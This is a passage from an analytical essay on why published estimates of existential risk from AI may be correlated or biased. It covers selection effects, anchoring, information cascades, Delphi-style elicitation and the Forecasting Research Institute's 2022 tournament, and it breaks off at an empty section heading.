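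AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, the median for the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

| Group | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk researchers, May 2021 | 44 | future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted | 30% | about 40% |
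| AI risk researchers, separate survey | 75 | existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (general version of the question) | part of the 1,489 who answered one of three versions | same | 10% | 18.3% |

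The medians come from different questions. Only the summit set a deadline. The 2021 survey asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and one respondent pointed out that this could describe a future far better than the present. Disempowerment is arguably a narrower outcome. Part of the gap between 30% and 5% may therefore come from the wording.

AI Impacts has found that the wording of a question can change the answers enormously. In the 2024 survey, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for automating every occupation was 2098. Answers to the extinction question varied much less with wording. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% across all three versions of the question, almost the same as for the general version alone.

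The jump in the median from 5% to 10% also looks bigger than the change in opinion behind it, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%.

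AI researchers in general are less likely than safety researchers to know one another, but they may have seen the same published numbers. AI Impacts reports that the paper on its 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. Some respondents in 2022 or later probably knew the earlier results.

Published polls may influence answers from AI systems even more strongly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgments, because they probably echo training data that includes published expert polls. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, all 241 answers together would carry about as much information as 1.25 independent ones. Listing them in a table next to the polls could also count some of the polls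 twice.

### Who joins the field and who gives a figure

People who dismiss existential risk seldom join the field, so low estimates are rare inside it. Nobody at the summit gave a probability below 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. If most published estimates come from people like those 3%, those estimates reflect the views of an unusual group.

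Selection alone could produce the gap between the summit and AI researchers at large. Suppose that only the 51% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least 10% went to work on AI safety. The 26% of all respondents who gave 25% or more would make up about half of this group, so its median would be about 25%, the same as at the summit, even though nobody had learned anything new or influenced anyone else. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people in the field know something others don't, though this doesn't prove that selection caused it.

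A self-selected group can give very different estimates from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University, which used a slightly changed version of the 2023 AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to the altered wording, the use of ranges instead of exact answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

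The AI Impacts surveys have their own selection problem, because most people invited don't respond. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Among respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If such people were one and a half times as likely to respond as others, they would make up 41% of those invited, and the median for everyone invited would be below 10%. If worried people were less likely to respond, the survey would understate the risk that researchers perceive. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

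Interviews add further selection. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, put the chance of human extinction at about half and at 10% or more, respectively. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. A compiler who added both figures to a table would be adding estimates from two people selected in the same way.

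Selection can also bias published estimates downward. The 2021 survey's results were higher than most of about 15 earlier estimates, although many of those came from people at the same organisations. The researcher who ran the survey suggested that optimists in the field are more willing to publish. They can sound like careful scientists when they call a risk small but worth attention, whereas someone who puts it at 70% may sound like a crank. One respondent to an earlier survey had noticed that they gave lower probabilities in conversation when a high one might put people off.

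If this happens often, published estimates understate how much risk the field sees, while the field may be too pessimistic compared with everyone else. These biases could partly cancel, but nobody knows how large they are. The evidence that anonymity alone raises estimates is also mixed, because three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than the 2021 one.

### Does learning about the risk make people worried?

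Specialists' views might differ from everyone else's because specialists know more. In his reply to Clarke, Emrik compared the problem to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed.

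Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a similar pattern among 111 AI experts. He asked how well they knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

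People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that the risks are overstated. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

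But the correlation is weak, and a few respondents could account for much of it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and were far less likely than others to think the risks overstated. Their average rating was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, the differences between the groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether familiarity matters among other AI experts.

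Even a strong correlation between knowledge of AI safety and concern about it wouldn't show which came first. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may read about it. Joining a community could also cause both, if new members pick up its vocabulary and opinions together. If learning causes concern, specialists may be responding to evidence that others haven't seen, and their estimates deserve extra weight. If concern comes first, their estimates partly reflect what they believed before they studied the subject. If both come from the community, part of the agreement among specialists comes from social influence.

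Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the arguments, but a five-minute passage can't show what years of study would do.

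### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, made a broader criticism of their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a single outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", had historically dominated the field. This approach draws on transhumanism, which favours using technology to move beyond human biological limits; longtermism, which gives great moral importance to the distant future; and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing.

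According to Cremer and Kemp, the approach holds that a future with the most advanced technology could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today must make sure humanity gets there, by exceptional means if necessary. They called for a wider range of theories and methods that give more weight to democratic values.

Shared values of this kind could affect estimates by changing what counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling other planets may count a comfortable but permanent stay on Earth as a catastrophe, while someone with more modest hopes would not. If most estimators hold the first view, their figures will be higher than a reader with the second view would expect, even if everyone agrees about what is likely to happen. Estimates of extinction alone avoid this problem, because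 whether any humans are alive doesn't depend on anyone's values.

One reply is that a person can worry about extinction without accepting any of these assumptions, and not everyone in the field accepts all of them. People with similar values also disagree about the numbers, as Ord and MacAskill did by a factor of more than ten, and about what counts as an existential catastrophe. The researcher who ran the 2021 survey would include the loss of 10% of the future's value, whereas Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of humanity's potential. Despite these differences, most people in the field could still share a bias.

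The 2026 summit prompted a similar dispute. One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them essays by central figures in that group, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays. This reply dealt more with the essays' influence than with the choice of invitees, though the organiser accepted that the group was selected to some extent.

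Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the summit. The commenter thought a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the prevailing view, and guessed that the summit would get a medium score on that test.

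## Experiments on anchoring and on seeing other people's estimates

Surveys record whom people say they follow, but people may not know how far someone else's number has moved their own. Experimenters can measure this by randomly assigning people to see different numbers, then comparing their answers to the same question. Most participants have been students, online volunteers or professionals in other fields, not people who have published existential risk estimates. The results therefore show how seeing other numbers could have affected the figures in the tables, and how large the effect might be.

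### A number seen first

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known example of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

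Psychologists often express such results as an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' answers divided by the difference between their anchors. Here the index is 20/55, or 36%. An index of 0% would mean that people ignored the anchor, and 100% would mean that the two groups' answers differed by as much as their anchors did.

Anchoring also affects professionals. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it. Everyone received the same information about the house except the list price, which the experimenters varied. In one experiment, raising the list price from $65,900 to $83,900 raised the agents' average appraisal from about $67,800 to $75,200, an anchoring index of 41%. The students' index was 48%. Few of the agents named the list price as a main influence on their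 judgment, so an estimator who sincerely denies being influenced by an earlier figure could be mistaken. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for agents.

Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) also replicated the basic effect when they repeated four anchoring questions in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants. Before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, for example, people read either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. Across the four questions, the two groups' answers differed by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, more than in the original study. Part of the difference was ordinary learning, because both statements were true and someone who learns that the distance exceeds 1,500 miles has good reason to drop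 any lower guess.

A reader who moves some way toward Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 may be right to do so, because Ord spent years on the subject. In the wheel experiment, the number was no evidence about Africa, so any movement toward it was a mistake. Experiments with arbitrary numbers show that people move toward a number even when they have no reason to, but cannot measure how much of a particular reader's movement toward Ord's estimate is unjustified.

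Anchoring also seems to require more than seeing a number. One early study reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested such incidental numbers in three studies and found little sign of an effect. Someone who reads a table of risk estimates and asks whether the true figure is higher or lower is in a situation much more like the wheel experiment than the restaurant study.

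Of the anchoring studies, Scott Plous's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989) is the closest to the subject of the tables. It reports six experiments, with more than 2,000 participants, on the likelihood of nuclear war. People who first considered whether the chance was above or below a very low percentage gave lower estimates than people who started from a very high one. Anchoring can therefore affect estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, at least among people who do not study it for a living.

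People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw it written as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and did not adjust far enough from there.

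Similarly, people tend to overestimate how likely a chain of events is. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on a single draw from a bag that was half red. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring on the 90%. If several authors judge by feel how likely a long chain of events is to end in catastrophe, they could all overestimate it for this reason without having seen one another's work. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps avoids this error but can introduce another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver probably erred by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more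 likely to survive the next.

### The same question in two formats

A question can itself give everyone who answers it the same anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the true value had only a 10% chance of lying beyond the value named. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds against the true value lying beyond them. If format made no difference, they should have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, or a 25% chance. Even odds are a natural starting point when someone asks for a probability, and the second group seems not to have moved far enough from them. When Tversky and Kahneman checked the answers against the facts, though, they found that the first group had been too extreme.

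A much larger effect appeared in a survey about human extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), introduces the results of a 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates. They were largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the project with FRI. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

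FRI then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different version of the questions. Respondents first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median, asked as a percentage | Median, asked as "1 in X" after examples | First divided by second |
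|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who retell this result sometimes mix figures from different rows. For example, titotal quotes both of the lower figures correctly but then compares the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI. The error hardly matters, since the drop is close to six orders of magnitude either way, but the compiled tables contain the same kind of copying error.

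The new version differed from the old one in both its "1 in X" format and its examples, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. Either version could have biased the answers. The examples of lightning and presidents may have drawn people toward very small numbers. But everyday percentages mostly run from 1 to 100, and 0.00001% is awkward to write, so the old version may have kept people above 1%. titotal suggests that people also give high answers because they confuse ignorance with humility. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think it overconfident to put the chance of an eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

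Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed a later test in an interview published as Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest remaining number. For these people, 1 in 10 million may have meant only that the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list. Karger allowed that they might be badly miscalibrated or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. He also recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%, which suggests that two people can use very different numbers for much the same opinion.

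The survey matters for compiled tables because a shared format correlates estimators' errors even without contact between them. Suppose the format shifts every answer in a survey by the same amount, typically three orders of magnitude (about half the gap FRI found), and each person's own error is typically one order. The shared shift then accounts for 9/10 of the error variance, so the correlation is 0.9 and ten answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. If the shared shift were typically half an order, the correlation would be 0.2 and the ten answers would be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones.

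Nobody knows which of these cases better describes experts. According to Rodriguez and Harris, FRI had not tried the second version on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. One might expect a smaller effect, because many experts had views on the subject before anyone asked them and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one among the graduates would change an estimate by a factor of about 700, which is more than most disagreements between the authors in the tables.

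Ord's estimates are some evidence against a large effect among people who have long thought about the subject. He wrote his figures as "1 in X", with asteroids at 1 in a million and AI at 1 in 10, yet his total is close to the median of the 2008 survey, whose respondents gave percentages. However, he chose the format himself, and he wasn't first shown a list of unlikely events such as lightning strikes.

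The result also doesn't show which version gave better answers. If extinction this century is very unlikely, the second version may have helped people express what they already believed. If it is not, the examples misled them. In the interview, Karger gave a small demonstration of an anchor that helped. He asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings were probably more common and moved to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the answer he gave of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but questions with known answers can be used to test formats properly. Karger said that FRI had begun such an experiment, with a few hundred people so far and early signs that some formats produce more accurate answers at low probabilities.

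### How a cascade starts

Anchoring on an irrelevant number is a mistake, but an information cascade can form even if everybody reasons correctly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory of cascades in 1992, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

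In a simple example, a danger is equally likely at the start to be serious or not. Each person has one private clue, which is right two times in three, and announces "serious" or "not serious".

1. The first person has only their own clue, so they announce what it indicates.
2. The second person can infer the first one's clue from the announcement. If their own clue agrees, they say the same. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel, and we can assume they go with their own.
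3. If the first two both said "serious", the third person knows of two clues in favour. Even if their own clue is against, the balance still favours "serious" by odds of 2 to 1, so they say "serious" whatever they have seen.
4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "serious" in any case and learns nothing from it. They are in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows.

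If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the third person. The probability of two right clues in a row is 4/9 and that of two wrong ones is 1/9, so the cascade that eventually forms is wrong one time in five. A hundred people may then agree on the basis of only the two clues that started the cascade. A majority vote based on all hundred clues would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In Goldman's terms, everyone from the third person on is a non-discriminating reflector, although none of them has been lazy or uncritical.

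Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised that cascades are fragile. One new public clue against the majority view reduces its lead from two clues to one. The next person whose own clue also goes against the majority then sees a tie, follows their own clue and breaks the cascade.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*. Six participants in turn drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back and publicly guessed which urn it came from. Correct guesses earned cash. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first few participants happened to draw misleading balls and the others followed their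 guesses.

Later work found that people set aside their own evidence less readily than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 such experiments. Most participants stuck with their own clue when they would have done better to follow the others. On average, they gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. This reluctance makes cascades less common and lets more private evidence become public. The finding may be a poor guide to existential risk, since a laboratory participant has just seen a ball, whereas many people who repeat a probability of extinction have no comparable evidence of their own.

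The theory also applies better to choices than to numbers. The cascade above depends on people having only two possible answers, which hides the clues of everyone after the second person. In 1993, In Ho Lee showed that if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their choices can reveal their evidence and wrong cascades need not last. In the example, the first person would report 67%. The second would report 50% with a clue against, or 80% with a clue in favour, so later readers could work out every clue from the reports in order. Decisions such as whether to treat a danger as a serious research topic are therefore more vulnerable to a classic cascade than the published percentages are.

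But this requires readers to know the order of the estimates and to work out who had already taken account of whom. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), examined what happens if people instead treat every earlier report as that person's own evidence. Suppose the odds start even, each clue doubles or halves them, and the first two clues are in favour and the next two against. The first two people report odds of 2 to 1 (67%) and 4 to 1 (80%). The third multiplies these to get 8, halves it for the clue against and reports 4 to 1, or 80%. The fourth multiplies 2, 4 and 4, halves the result and reports 16 to 1, or 94%. The right answer is 50%, because the four clues balance. Everyone uses their own evidence honestly, and the only error is that the third and fourth people count earlier clues more than once.

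### Seeing the answers of a whole group

In a cascade, the earliest people have an outsized influence. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied what happens when people see each other's estimates all at once. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year. Each person answered the same question five times and earned more for accurate answers. Between rounds, some groups saw everyone's estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw neither.

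In the groups that saw other people's answers, the estimates moved closer together, but the collective estimate did not become correspondingly more accurate. The true answer more often fell near the edge of the group's range or outside it, yet participants became more confident.

The formulas for correlated errors show how much false confidence can result when people see each other's estimates. Suppose ten people make independent errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The standard error of their average is 0.32. Each person then sees the average and moves halfway toward it. The average and its error do not change, but the visible spread falls from 1 to 0.5. An outsider who assumes the estimates are independent would now calculate a standard error of 0.16. Nobody has learned anything new about the question, but the errors now have a correlation of 0.23.

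Individuals still gain from this. In the example, each person's typical error falls from 1 to 0.57, because the average was more accurate than most of the individual estimates. In a reply to Lorenz and colleagues the same year, Simon Farrell showed that social influence had tended to make individual estimates more accurate in their data. Seeing other people's estimates therefore helps someone who wants one good number for their own decisions, but a group whose members have done so is less useful to someone trying to learn from it.

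Zhi Da and Xing Huang found the same conflict on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict company earnings (*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2020). The more of the site's information users viewed before making a forecast, the less weight they gave to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all the forecasts became less accurate. Users who chose to look might have differed from those who didn't, so Da and Huang worked with the site to hide other users' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. The average was again more accurate when forecasts were independent, and in 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts until users had submitted their own.

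Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola obtained a more favourable result for social influence in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, divided them into groups of 40, and had each person answer questions, such as how many sweets a jar held, three times. In two types of group, people saw their contacts' average answer between rounds. Everyone had the same number of contacts in the first type, while in the second, one central person was connected to everybody else. Control groups saw no one else's answers.

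Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the estimates converged and the group's average became more accurate. Becker and colleagues attributed the gain to the tendency of people who were already close to the truth to revise less. For example, if the true answer is 10 and two people say 12 and 30, their average is 21. If the first person moves a tenth of the way to that average and the second moves halfway, their new estimates are 12.9 and 25.5, which average 19.2.

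In groups with a central person, the average moved toward that person's opinion. This made the average more accurate when the truth lay in that direction and less accurate when it did not. The result is consistent with Fernandes's model, in which one central expert's original estimate can receive about half the total weight.

Lorenz and colleagues also used groups without a central person, so the shape of the network does not explain why they found no similar improvement in the average estimate. Their experiment could have missed a modest improvement because it had only a dozen groups, whereas Becker and colleagues had nearly three times as many, each more than three times as large. Both studies found that influence makes estimates more alike, but only Becker and colleagues found that it also improves the average.

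For existential risk, a lot depends on whether the people who hold firm are right. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar may have counted one layer and know that their answer is fairly good. Estimators of extinction risk never learn how accurate they were, so there is no reason to expect the more confident ones to be more accurate. If the most stubborn people in the field are the furthest off, the same process moves the average away from the truth. The field also looks more like the groups with a centre than those without one. Clarke's respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as almost anyone else, and most newcomers first see numbers from a few books and surveys.

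### Procedures that keep first judgments separate

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinions without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organiser sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and asks everyone to reconsider. After a few rounds, the organiser combines the final answers, usually by taking the median. Anonymity is supposed to stop people from giving way to the most senior or talkative person in the group.

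An early use of the Delphi method dealt with a subject close to existential risk. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after five questionnaires the range had narrowed to 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final range was closer to the truth, and the results of Lorenz and colleagues show that estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

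Delphi has done fairly well on questions whose answers can be checked. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) counted the published comparisons. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright cautioned that many of these experiments used students, simplified versions of the method and questions from almanacs. The evidence supports using Delphi for questions that people know something about, but it provides little information about how the method performs at probabilities of 1% or less.

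The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent version of Delphi. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, describes the steps. Experts look into the question on their own and give a private first estimate, with a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with the help of a facilitator, mainly to find out whether people understood the question differently or had different evidence. Each expert then gives a private second estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

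Researchers have tested IDEA on geopolitical questions that soon resolved and on measurements from the Great Barrier Reef that became available after the experts had answered. Estimates tended to improve after discussion, and group averages were generally more accurate than the typical individual's estimate. IDEA has been tested far less often than Delphi, and its tests too concern quantities that somebody could later measure.

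Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate harm from AI systems. They break a scenario into parts, such as the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds and the resulting damage. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, both for attackers with help from AI and for attackers without it, and a computer simulation combines the estimates. Most of the testing so far has been on cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars, but the method is also meant for biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

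This use of IDEA adds little evidence about whether IDEA works. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm linked directly to AI, which makes such models hard to check. Private first estimates keep one expert's number from influencing another's, but all the experts answer questions about the same scenario, divided into the same steps. If the scenario leaves out an important route to harm, every estimate is too low by the same amount. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as additional estimators, because few people know both AI and the relevant field well, but copies of one model would share a background even more than human experts do.

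Few authors in the tables took part in anything so formal. Aird and others have encouraged people who discuss existential risk to follow an easier practice and state two numbers, one for their independent impression and one for their overall view after taking account of what other people think.

Suppose someone's own reasoning leads her to estimate a risk at 1%, but colleagues she respects average 10%. If she gives both figures equal weight on a logarithmic scale, her overall estimate is 3.2%. This may well be the best number for her own decisions. But if a compiler lists it next to her colleagues' figures, the table counts their opinions twice, once in their own rows and again in hers. If she also states the 1%, the compiler can use that instead.

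People may not be able to separate their independent impression from what they have heard from others. Someone who has talked about a risk every week for years has formed their "own" view partly from those conversations. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that warning participants about anchors did not remove the anchors' influence, so knowing about the problem is not enough to solve it. An independent impression is therefore most credible if the person wrote it down before hearing other people's numbers. If they reconstruct it later, they can leave out deliberate deference, but much of the anchoring may remain.

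Researchers have hardly tested the practice. The nearest evidence is the Estimize experiment, in which people could not see other forecasts before submitting their own, a much stronger safeguard than a label.

### Whether many anchors cancel

Aird's hope that many anchors would partly cancel can be tried out on the figures in his own sheet.

The eight converted estimates of total risk run from 1.25% to 51%, with a geometric mean of 10%. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and a reader has independently reached the same figure. If she then reads the table and moves 36% of the way toward their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, the same fraction as in the wheel experiment, her estimate rises to 0.52%, about five times the true risk. None of the estimates in the table would lower hers, because the lowest is more than twelve times the true value.

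A second reader who began at 30% would move to 20%. The two readers' estimates, which initially differed by a factor of 300, would then differ by a factor of 38, so a survey taken after both had read the table would show more agreement than one taken before. Although the estimates in the table vary, readers converge because they all see the same set of estimates, which as a whole pulls them toward the same value.

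If each reader remembered a different row, their errors would differ somewhat more, but their estimates would be no more accurate on average. If the true risk were 0.1%, and readers all started at the right answer and each moved 36% of the way toward one row, they would end up between about 0.25% and 0.94%, all too high. Readers probably do not give the rows equal attention. The most familiar are probably the Oxford survey's total and Ord's, which are both a little below 20%.

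The hope is more reasonable where the estimates disagree by orders of magnitude. For engineered pandemics, the sheet lists estimates of 3%, 2%, 0.0002% and 0.0001%, which have a geometric mean of 0.019%. A reader who takes all four seriously, rather than dismissing the two low figures as outliers, has anchors far above and far below most plausible answers. The other estimates would then partly offset even a large error in one of them.

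If the true total risk were about 10%, the anchors in the eight-row table would also cancel out. The argument that anchors cancel out therefore assumes that the estimates are right on average, which is what a reader would want to establish with independent estimates.

Aird's blank spreadsheet has better support, because hiding other people's forecasts improved the average on Estimize. But Estimize kept the forecasts people made before seeing others' and used them in its average, whereas a reader who fills in the blank sheet usually doesn't share it. If some of those readers later publish estimates, their first numbers would be worth recording alongside the published ones.

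## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions to 169 people over the same few months, whereas the compiled tables mix answers to different questions from different years. The tournament offered participants money for forecasting well and for persuading one another.

### Who took part and how it worked

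The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and the remaining 15 were generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

The experts also had closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Much of the discussion of existential risk takes place within the movement. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Attending a meetup is a weak tie, but many of these experts had probably heard the same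 arguments, and some of the same numbers, before the tournament began.

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first forecast individually, then joined teams in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments. Each team summarized its members' reasons, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

For forecasts about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require a known outcome. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons. In an earlier randomised experiment on questions with known outcomes, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

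Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, but superforecasters were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. She suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, the superforecasters, like the experts, were not all strangers to one another.

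Participants also saw earlier estimates. One participant recalled that the background material for the AI question included Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. This participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord and Carlsmith as the pessimistic extreme and were uneasy about going higher.

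### Two medians that stayed apart

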